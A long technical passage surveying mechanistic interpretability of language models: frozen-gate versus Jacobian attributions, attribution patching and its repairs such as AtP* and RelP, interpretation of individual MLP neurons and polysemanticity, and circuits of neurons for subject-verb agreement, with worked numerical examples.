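Take a single SiLU neuron. It multiplies its weighted sum z by a gate s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. One option is to freeze the gate at its current value, which gives a line through zero with slope s(z). The other is to take the derivative, which in a full layer becomes the Jacobian. The derivative also counts the movement of the gate:

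SiLU′(z) = s(z) + z s(z)(1 − s(z))

| z | SiLU(z) | Slope with frozen gate | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.928 | 0.982 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 |

At z = −2 the two slopes have opposite signs. If z rises slightly to −1.9, the neuron's output falls from −0.238 to −0.247. The derivative is by definition the right tool for small changes, and it predicts this fall correctly. The frozen gate predicts a rise to −0.226.

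The frozen gate is better than the derivative for splitting up the neuron's current output, because its slope times z is exactly SiLU(z), with no constant left over. The derivative times z gives 0.928 at z = 1, which is 27% too much, and 0.18 at z = −2, where the output is −0.24. The frozen gate also correctly predicts the effect of one large change, reducing z from 1 to 0, which lowers the output by 0.731. The derivative predicts a drop of 0.928. With ReLU the two slopes are the same, because the gate is 0 or 1 and a small step does not change it.

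In a gated MLP the difference is larger. For SwiGLU at an input x*, freezing the whole Swish output gives the matrix

W_out diag(Swish(W_gate x*)) W_up

and the Jacobian adds a second matrix for the input's effect on the gates:

W_out diag(Swish′(W_gate x*) ⊙ W_up x*) W_gate

The gated ReLU neuron with activation x² shows what the second matrix does. At x = 3 the activation is 9. Multiplying the frozen slope, 3, by the input also gives 9, but the derivative is 6 and gives 18, twice the activation, because it counts the input once for each of the two factors.

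### A language model as one matrix per token

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the gates of entire transformers. Besides the activation functions, this means holding constant the attention weights and the number by which each normalisation layer divides. Many current models have no constant vectors in their layers, so what remains for a given text is

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

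where xᵢ is the starting vector of token i, y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, and Jᵢ is a matrix that depends on the whole text. The method needs no training. For eight tokens, computing all the matrices of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took about ten seconds.

In the revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the sum matches the output of Qwen 3 14B with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives a result far from the output. That comparison is a little unfair, because a constant must be added to that product to reproduce the function's value, just as the equation of a tangent line needs a constant as well as a slope.

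The tiny error shows that Golden's code is correct, but it is weak evidence that the matrices explain the model. For any function with output y at a non-zero input x, the matrix yxᵀ/(x·x) reproduces y exactly at x but contains no information about how the function works. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own weights, but they too are valid only at a single point. Golden calls them "pointwise" linear, as opposed to piecewise linear, and notes that the matrices would be very different a short distance away.

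Golden interpreted each matrix by splitting it into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength, and looking up the tokens closest to each direction. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in a Llama model corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", which could plausibly come next. Very few directions dominate the matrices. One measure of how many is the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

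The measurement does not fully support Golden's conclusion that language models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. Rank describes how a matrix acts on all possible inputs, but each of these matrices is valid for only one input.

A small steering experiment gives some reason to think the matrices carry over to other inputs. Golden computed a matrix at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token vectors of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper presents three such examples as pilot results, too few to tell how often the method works.

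### Tracing a learned feature back through an MLP

Researchers can use the ordinary Jacobian for a different purpose, to find out what makes a feature fire. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Each feature has a direction e and fires when e·a passes a threshold, where a is the vector that the autoencoder reads from the MLP layer. A single feature often draws on a large share of the layer's neurons, so examining them one by one explains little. The gradient of e·a with respect to the layer's input x combines the neurons' contributions into one vector v in the residual stream. Researchers can then compare v with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, or with the output of each attention head.

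Exploratory case studies on one- and two-layer GELU models show what this method can find and where it fails. One feature seemed to fire only on the token for an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in Python code. That token scored highest against v out of 48,262 tokens. But an unrelated Hindi character also scored high, and when the researchers ran the model on it, the feature fired, though more weakly. The usual method of looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly had missed this.

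Another feature fired on the "'t" in words such as "doesn't". On one example, the gradient missed most of the effect of attention to earlier words. Attention's contribution was only 0.34 in the linear scores, but replacing the attention output with one from a different text changed the feature's value by 1.12.

How well v works depends heavily on whether the feature is active. For a feature in the two-layer model, the researchers computed v at 48 inputs that covered the range of the feature's values. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.70 among the 24 inputs with the highest values, 0.31 among the other 24, and 0.11 between the two groups. A single vector can therefore summarise what drives the feature on inputs where it is active, but it is a poor guide to what would activate the feature on an input where it is inactive.

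The choice between derivative and frozen value comes up again with normalisation, which divides a vector by its own size. A derivative ignores any change along the vector itself, because the division cancels it, whereas freezing the divisor keeps that change. For the "'t" feature, freezing made the vectors from different inputs much more alike. The cosine similarity between the vectors for "testing" and "doesn't" was 0.77 with a frozen divisor and 0.32 with the derivative. Yet the derivative agreed better with the effect of removing components. For other features the frozen divisor agreed better, so either choice needs to be checked.

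### Estimating an intervention from a gradient

The check in these cases was an intervention, and the most common kind is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, the original and a patch prompt that differs in some controlled way. They then run the original again, but overwrite the activation of one component n with the value it had on the patch prompt. The effect of the component is

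L(original run with n overwritten) − L(original run)

where L is a number that captures the behaviour of interest. For example, a model should complete "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". L could be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", and the patch prompt could swap the roles of the two names.

This measures a real effect, but it requires one run of the model per component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP*. Attribution patching replaces the extra runs with a first-order estimate:

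(n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

The derivative comes from the original run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. This method applies the Jacobian approach to everything between the component and L, and it fails wherever the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of a large step.

The table shows this for a single unit whose output σ(z) contributes 2σ(z) to L, when the patch changes its weighted sum z.

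| Function | z, original | z, patch | True effect on L | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| ReLU | 3 | −1 | −6 | −8 |
| GELU | −3 | 3 | 6 | −0.14 |
| Logistic | 6 | 0 | −0.995 | −0.03 |

An inactive ReLU neuron has zero slope, so the estimate is zero even when the patch turns the neuron on. With GELU, the estimate has the wrong sign. The logistic function is close to its maximum and nearly flat at z = 6, so the estimate is more than 30 times too small. Attention weights saturate in the same way when one token already gets almost all the attention.

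The problem depends partly on where the researcher patches. If they overwrite the ReLU neuron's activation instead of its weighted sum, the activation changes from 0 to 3, and the estimate of 3 × 2 = 6 is correct. But a large patch can still switch neurons in later layers on or off, which can make the estimate wrong.

A second failure comes from cancellation. Suppose a component raises L by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the estimate of the reduction is 11% too large, the estimated total effect is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, and the component looks irrelevant.

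### Three repairs

Kramár and colleagues corrected both problems in a method they call AtP*. For the vectors that determine attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 10. Averaging over a 12-layer model with the paper's scaling gives a score of about 0.9, which puts the component back in the ranking.

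In the test that Kramár and colleagues plotted for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the improvement came from the attention correction. They also highlighted three MLP neurons whose estimates improved drastically with the second correction. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its original estimate must have been wrong for another reason. AtP* has no equivalent of the attention correction for MLP neurons, so the switched-off neuron in the table would still get a score of zero. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide what to patch first, and then actually patching the top candidates. To check for important components they missed, they also patch random groups of the remaining ones.

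Integrated gradients does handle the switched-off neuron. Instead of taking the slope at the starting point, it averages the slope along the straight path from the original activation to the patched one:

(n_patch − n_original) · average of ∂L/∂n along the path

For the ReLU neuron that moves from −1 to 3, the slope of L is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 2 for the rest. The average slope is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives 6, the true effect. In practice, one samples only some of the points on the path. Ten evenly spaced points starting at −1 include seven where the neuron is on, which gives an estimate of 5.6. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

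Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the cost of attribution patching and changed the slope. Their method, relevance patching, multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes a network's output backwards over its parts. In a transformer this mostly amounts to freezing gates:

- For GELU and SiLU, the gate stays constant and only the factor z counts.
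- In normalisation layers, the divisor stays constant.
- Where two parts of a gated MLP multiply each other, each gets half of the credit. This is the half rule.
- Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient.

The half rule corrects the double counting in the x² neuron. It halves the derivative at x = 3 from 6 to 3, and multiplying that by the input gives 9, the actual activation. There is also a rule for freezing attention weights, but the researchers did not use it in their experiments.

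To test the method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computed real patching effects on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, and correlated them with the estimates. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates are perfectly proportional to the real effects, apart from a constant shift. These are the results for the outputs of MLP layers:

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
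| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

In GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates were useless, and freezing made them nearly perfect. The gains for attention outputs were mostly smaller, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching did slightly better than RelP on these outputs, at 0.979 against 0.962. RelP did worst in the largest model, where it reached 0.622 for MLP outputs and 0.549 for the residual stream. One model of that size is not enough to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 figures hold for current models.

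It is unclear why freezing helps so much. It doesn't improve the estimate for a switched-off neuron. For the GELU neuron that moves from −3 to 3, the frozen gate gives an estimate of 0.016, while the true effect is 6. Freezing probably helps because patches are large changes, and a frozen gate is exact for a change all the way to zero, as with the SiLU neuron. But RelP freezes both the activation functions and the normalisation layers, so these results don't show how much each contributes. The scores are also sums over all coordinates of a layer's output at one token position, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates for single neurons are equally good.

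In a second test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP and integrated gradients with ten steps to select the sparse-autoencoder features of Pythia-70M that matter for matching a verb to its subject, then removed everything else. The features RelP selected preserved about as much of the model's performance as those selected by integrated gradients, and RelP's circuits of individual neurons did somewhat better.

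### Plateaus between two inputs

All these estimates extrapolate from the original input, and sometimes nothing at that input indicates what a large step will do. Two ReLU neurons are enough to show this:

y = ReLU(10t − 4.5) − ReLU(10t − 5.5)

The output is 0 until t = 0.45, rises to 1 by t = 0.55 and then stays there. The slope is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the gradient at either end predicts that t has no effect, even though moving t from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

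Experiments on GPT-2 Large have found the same shape in a real model. The researchers took two texts that differ only in the last token, moved the activation at that token in small steps from one text's value to the other's near the start of the model, and ran the remaining layers at each step. They tracked the relative distance

|y − y_A| / (|y − y_A| + |y − y_B|)

where y is the model's output at a given step and y_A and y_B are its outputs for the two texts. For some pairs this distance rose fairly evenly from 0 to 1. For others it barely moved at first, changed abruptly somewhere in the middle, and then barely moved again. The flat parts are called activation plateaus.

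The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with every layer between the change and the measurement, so no single layer produces them. Holding the attention outputs at their average over all steps hardly changed the curves, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. A version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation had nearly identical curves, but its developers fine-tuned it from the original, so it may have inherited them.

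At the jump, the Jacobians of the MLP layers were much larger than on either side. More neurons also changed sign per unit of distance there, as the polytope lens would predict. Computing only the gradient at one of the two texts would miss all this, because that gradient describes the plateau that text lies on. The published curves cover only a few example pairs in one model, so they don't show how common plateaus are. But they mean that a small gradient is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

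### Why the gates are open

Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's gate opens only in French text, while its other weighted sum measures whether the current word is a noun. On a French sentence, the frozen-gate map correctly shows that noun-related directions in the residual stream drive the neuron's output, but it doesn't show that the gate is open because the text is French. The map includes all of W_up and W_out but reduces W_gate, a third of the layer's parameters, to one number per neuron.

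The Jacobian does include W_gate, but it only describes the effect of small changes, and replacing French with English is a large one. If the gate is firmly closed in English, the neuron will contribute almost nothing to the Jacobian at an English sentence. RelP's half rule assigns half of the credit for the neuron's output to the gate, so French gets some of the credit. But the half is a convention, and it is the same for every neuron, however important its gate is.

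The gate's own input is easier to analyse because it is a weighted sum, w_gate · x. Since x is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier layers, a researcher can calculate how much each layer contributed to opening the gate. Those layers have gates too, so for a single input the researcher has to repeat the analysis one layer further back each time. Another approach is to collect many inputs that open one neuron's gate and look for what they have in common.

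## What can be learned from when each neuron fires?

Finding what a neuron's strongest inputs have in common explains only half of what the neuron does, because it leaves out the neuron's output direction. Since 2021, researchers have interpreted MLP layers by looking at both.

### A neuron as a key and a value

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed treating an MLP layer as a key-value memory. A neuron's input direction wᵢ is the key, and the weighted sum wᵢ · x measures how well the residual-stream vector x matches it. The output direction uᵢ is the value, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. To see what a value does, researchers multiply uᵢ by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest products and suppresses those with the lowest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron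 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, interpret neurons similarly, as vectors that steer the model's output when the context activates them.

Neuron 7312 in layer 41 of Google's Gemma 3 27B activates on words about apologizing and also promotes them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists four of the texts that activate it. Its activation peaks on the words "apologies", "apology", "apologize" and "apology", at 23.0, 17.1, 13.1 and 12.8. The tokens it promotes most are "apologize", "apology", "apologies", "apologizing" and "apologized". So at the word "apologies" in "So first, my apologies for taking a month", the layer adds a direction that promotes these tokens, multiplied by 23, to the residual stream.

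The next word in that text is "for", which is not a form of "apology", so the neuron probably marks the topic for the 20 layers that follow rather than predicting the next token. Few neurons are this easy to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this one while looking for neurons related to distress, using a language model to filter the candidates for those about distress or apology.

The tokens that this neuron suppresses, such as "Pension" and fragments of code, have no obvious connection with apologies. They would matter if the activation were negative, because the layer would then add the output direction in reverse and promote them. This effect would be small in a GELU neuron, whose activation never falls below about −0.17, but Gemma's neurons are gated, so their activations can be strongly negative.

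### Gated neurons have two input directions

Let g = w_gate · x and p = w_up · x be the two weighted sums that a gated neuron takes of its input. In a SwiGLU layer the activation is Swish(g) · p. If g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, and the activation is close to

g · p = ¼[(g + p)² − (g − p)²]

The first square is large when x points along w_gate + w_up, and the second is large when x points along w_gate − w_up. The neuron therefore detects two patterns, and the sign of its activation shows which one is present.

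| g | p | Activation | g · p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15.7 | 16 |
| 4 | −4 | −15.7 | −16 |
| −4 | 4 | −0.29 | −16 |
| −4 | −4 | 0.29 | 16 |

The last two rows show that the formula fails when the gate is closed. It also doesn't single out one direction unless g and p have similar sizes. With g = 8 and p = 2, the product is still 16, but the neuron is mostly sensitive to changes along w_up.

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B. At strong activations, the direction each neuron was most sensitive to roughly matched the prediction on average. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common. They found that w_gate and w_up are nearly perpendicular, which makes the directions detected by positive and negative activations nearly perpendicular too, so the two patterns need not be related. They recommend treating each gated neuron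 as two units, one for each sign. A researcher who pools both signs may conclude that a neuron has two unrelated meanings when each sign has only one.

### Writing a description and testing it

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and save the passages where the neuron is most active. A person or a language model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. To test the description, another language model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the description's score. Finally, the researchers ablate the neuron to see whether the original model's output changes as the description suggests.

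Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the description and prediction steps in 2023 and applied them to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who had started the project, recalls in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In 2024, Choi and colleagues applied automated description to newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

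Recent results are much better. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and write descriptions. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
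- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description, token by token. The simulated values recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, counted as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass with a vague description. If a neuron fires on "Colorado", the description "American states" would also separate its texts from random ones. The simulation is harder to pass this way, because it has to predict when and how strongly the neuron fires, and its score depends on how the activations affect the model. The written texts show that the descriptions include something that makes the neurons fire, but not that they include everything that does.

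A description based only on inputs can miss a neuron's function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, discuss a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires in prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). The automatic description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so looking up the tokens promoted by its output vector would also give the wrong answer unless the sign were reversed.

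Ablation can catch such mistakes, but removing a single neuron often changes little because many neurons may contribute to one prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for sets of neurons that produce a behaviour together.

### Starting from a concept

Sparse probing starts with a concept and looks for neurons that track it, rather than starting with a neuron and looking for what it responds to. It requires labeled texts, such as comments marked toxic or non-toxic. The researcher computes the difference between each neuron's average activations on the two groups, keeps the k neurons with the largest differences, and trains a small classifier on those alone. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron carries much of the information about the concept.

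Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test on 113 tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, programming code and factual recall. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across eight models, the best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.81 and 0.86. A single feature from a transcoder, a sparse imitation of the MLP layer, scored between 0.76 and 0.85. It scored lower than the neuron in every model, even though most of the transcoders offered many more units to choose from. All these scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best layer for each task by its score on the test data.

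A high score also doesn't mean that a neuron stands for the concept. A neuron that fires on swear words would do well at detecting toxic comments, but it would miss a polite threat. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this with 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security". The negative examples contained only one of the two words in the relevant place. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron per phrase gave an average AUC of 0.89, and eight neurons gave 0.99. But the text that most strongly activated the best single neuron for each phrase never contained that phrase, whereas for transcoder features it did in 76% of cases.

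The neurons evidently respond somewhat to the phrase but much more to things the test data didn't include. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched the phrase in 20% of cases, a higher rate than in the dense model, perhaps because Gemma 4 26B has many more neurons.

This may not matter for practical detection. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to find harmful text without training anything. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

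### Strong and weak activations

The main objection is that many neurons are polysemantic, so the inputs that make them fire have nothing in common to describe. Cammarata recounts well-known evidence from a 2023 Anthropic study, in which raters scored the neurons of a one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

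The number of neurons that count as polysemantic depends partly on how broad a concept may be. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if "mammal" is a concept and two if only species are. The number also depends on how strong an activation must be to count.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to measure the effect of activation strength. They showed a language model ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, the model did about as well on the neurons of Gemma 3 4B as on transcoder features. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse on the neurons.

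A neuron with two meanings can still pass the test. If five of the ten excerpts are about cooking and five about tax law, a judge can match a new excerpt about either to the neuron. Passing therefore shows only that a neuron's strong activations are recognisable, not that they have a single theme. The lower scores over the wider range are harder to dismiss, because they mean that a judge often couldn't recognise the neuron at all.

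Weak activations may not matter much, however. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss was 2.0 before, perplexity would have risen by about 6%. Most of a neuron's effect came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which is also where descriptions predict best. But the loss was averaged over ordinary text, so weak activations could still matter for a few rare inputs.

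### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

If a neuron has several meanings, researchers can describe each one separately. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations and sort them into five groups by the similarity of their text. A language model then writes a description of each group. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", the descriptions included quantities and time periods for one group and indefinite articles for another.

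To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, and measured how often the neuron was more active on these than on random texts (the AUC). For GPT-2 XL, the single descriptions from the OpenAI project scored 0.64. PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.65, and the best of the five averaged 0.85. Choosing the best of five after seeing the scores would help almost any method, so the 0.85 may not reflect a large improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM's average was 0.52, which is close to guessing, and the best of five reached 0.71. Because the number of groups is fixed, PRISM also can't determine how many meanings a neuron has, only whether the five descriptions resemble each other.

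*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary from neuron to neuron. One AI agent proposes everything the neuron might respond to, others break the proposal into simple conditions and group them, and a final agent rewrites each description several times based on its score. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. The method found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

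Tigges and colleagues, in contrast, found that most neurons in the Qwen model they studied have only one meaning or one that matters far more than the rest. The two studies used different models and counted meanings differently. Liu and colleagues grouped verbal descriptions, while Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's firings by the upstream neurons that caused them and the downstream neurons that used them. A neuron that fires on texts about two different topics can therefore have two meanings by the first method and one by the second, as with the "John" neuron.

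A third method changes the network itself. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits one neuron into several subunits whose sum is exactly the original. It collects the inputs that activate the neuron most and records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. It then groups inputs with similar contributions and gives each group its own subunit.

Suppose a neuron in an image model takes input from three earlier units with weights 3, 2 and 1. The first unit activates it on pictures of dogs, the second on pictures of violins, and the third contributes equally to both. The dog subunit then has weights (3, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit has weights (0, 2, 0.5). If the units have activations of 1, 0 and 2, the dog subunit gives 4 and the violin subunit gives 1, which add up to the 5 that the original neuron would compute before its non-linear function.

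Any division of a neuron's weights into parts that sum exactly to the original, even a random one, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Evidence that the subunits are meaningful therefore has to come from the images that activate them. Bağcı and colleagues developed DUNE on vision models, and applying it to gated language models would need an extra step. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so splitting both creates products between parts of different subunits, such as the gate of one and the input of another, and it isn't clear which subunit these products should be assigned to.

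### Is polysemanticity mostly a misreading?

Cammarata argues that most neurons don't need splitting because their meanings are related. Under this proposal, called recursive generalization, a neuron learns one pattern early in training, then picks up others related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who examines it only at the end of training, the neuron appears to combine two unrelated things. Cammarata has also reinterpreted an early vision neuron that responded to both cats and cars, long a standard example of polysemanticity, as a detector for a V shape that both contain. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had considered a hidden similarity of this kind but thought an unrelated mixture was more likely.

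A researcher can use one of a neuron's meanings to find the others if those meanings grew out of each other, but not if the network packed unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. According to the essay, these numbers depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

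People with enough imagination can connect almost any two concepts, so a link found after the fact is weak evidence. Watching a neuron through training, as with "iy", gives stronger evidence because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. Another useful check would be to give judges texts from two unrelated neurons and see how often they find a connection.

Shone and Dunlap provide separate support from neurons' outputs. In the cases they sampled from language models, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that later layers usually receive a single message from a neuron, though the neuron may still respond to unrelated inputs.

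Cammarata's essay drew strong criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since one can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

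testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem, which applies equally to Tigges and colleagues. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and researchers describe neurons using text they already have. Shone and Dunlap likewise list, among the reasons the field turned away from neurons, an earlier finding that explanations change with the dataset. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on web text may therefore fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

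### Training a model to have readable neurons

The function with which Elhage and colleagues raised the share of readable neurons is SoLU, the softmax linear unit, which took the place of GELU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax divides the exponential of each coordinate by the sum of all the exponentials, so a larger input to one neuron lowers the softmax values of the others in its layer. When each input is multiplied by its softmax value, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give the first neuron an activation of about 3.8, while inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) give each neuron only 0.25. A concept that has its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, but one spread over many neurons shrinks. This favors assigning concepts to single neurons.

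On its own, SoLU made the model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation layer after it removed this performance loss, but probably also some of the interpretability benefit. When SoLU shrinks a whole vector uniformly, normalisation scales it back up. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets concepts spread over many neurons survive as small activations, which a researcher looking only at large ones would miss.

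With the normalisation layer in place, researchers could see a rough order in what neurons respond to. Early layers often assemble tokens into words and meanings, middle layers contain more abstract features, and late layers turn concepts back into tokens.

Architectural changes made for other reasons may also affect how easy neurons are to interpret. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier that provided some early examples of polysemanticity, with changes other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn better. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata puts the share at 99–100% in the new version, which has the same size and training data.

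## Can a behaviour be traced through a small set of neurons?

Removing a single neuron often changes little, so researchers who want to explain a behaviour look for a set of neurons that produce it together, and the connections between them. They call this a circuit.

### How to test a circuit

A graph can represent a model's computation on one text. Each node is a unit, such as a neuron at one token position, and an edge links two nodes if one influences the other. A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for one behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so finding a circuit means choosing from about 459,000 neurons at every token position.

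Arora and colleagues score a circuit C with two measures from earlier work. Both need a number m that captures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" after "The parents". With m averaged over test sentences, the measures are

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the value of m for the intact model. For m(C), the researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average activation. For m(rest), they set only the circuit's nodes to their averages, and for m(∅), they set all nodes to their averages. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with all nodes averaged, 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the rest intact. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

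A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a low completeness is good, because it measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated. This matters when a model has redundant components. Suppose that two neurons a and b both have an activation of 1, that ablation sets them to 0, and that m = min(a + b, 1) measures the behaviour. A circuit containing only a has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because b alone keeps m at 1 when a is ablated. Only a circuit containing both neurons gets a perfect score on both measures.

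The choice of average also affects what a good score means. If the averages come from sentences of the same kind, they already contain what those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply what differs, which here is whether the subject is singular or plural. When the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention layers also keep working as usual.

### Matching a verb to its subject

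Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. They used four types of sentence, from simple ones like "The parents" to ones where another noun comes between subject and verb, like "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence had a partner with the opposite grammatical number. For each type, they computed attribution scores on 300 pairs, took the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

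In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than similarly scoring circuits made of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons, which made neurons look much worse for building circuits than they are.

The difference comes from W_out, the matrix that maps the neurons' activations to the layer's output. Suppose a layer has a four-dimensional output and one important neuron, whose output direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If its activation is 2, it adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the residual stream. Before W_out, a researcher can keep this contribution by keeping one number. After W_out, the researcher has to keep all four coordinates, which also contain contributions from every other neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to the hidden vector having a privileged basis, which the output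 lacks.

Circuit size also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. With RelP, which freezes the gates, they no longer had to be larger, and about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each token position where the circuit uses it) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, activations again gave much smaller circuits than outputs.

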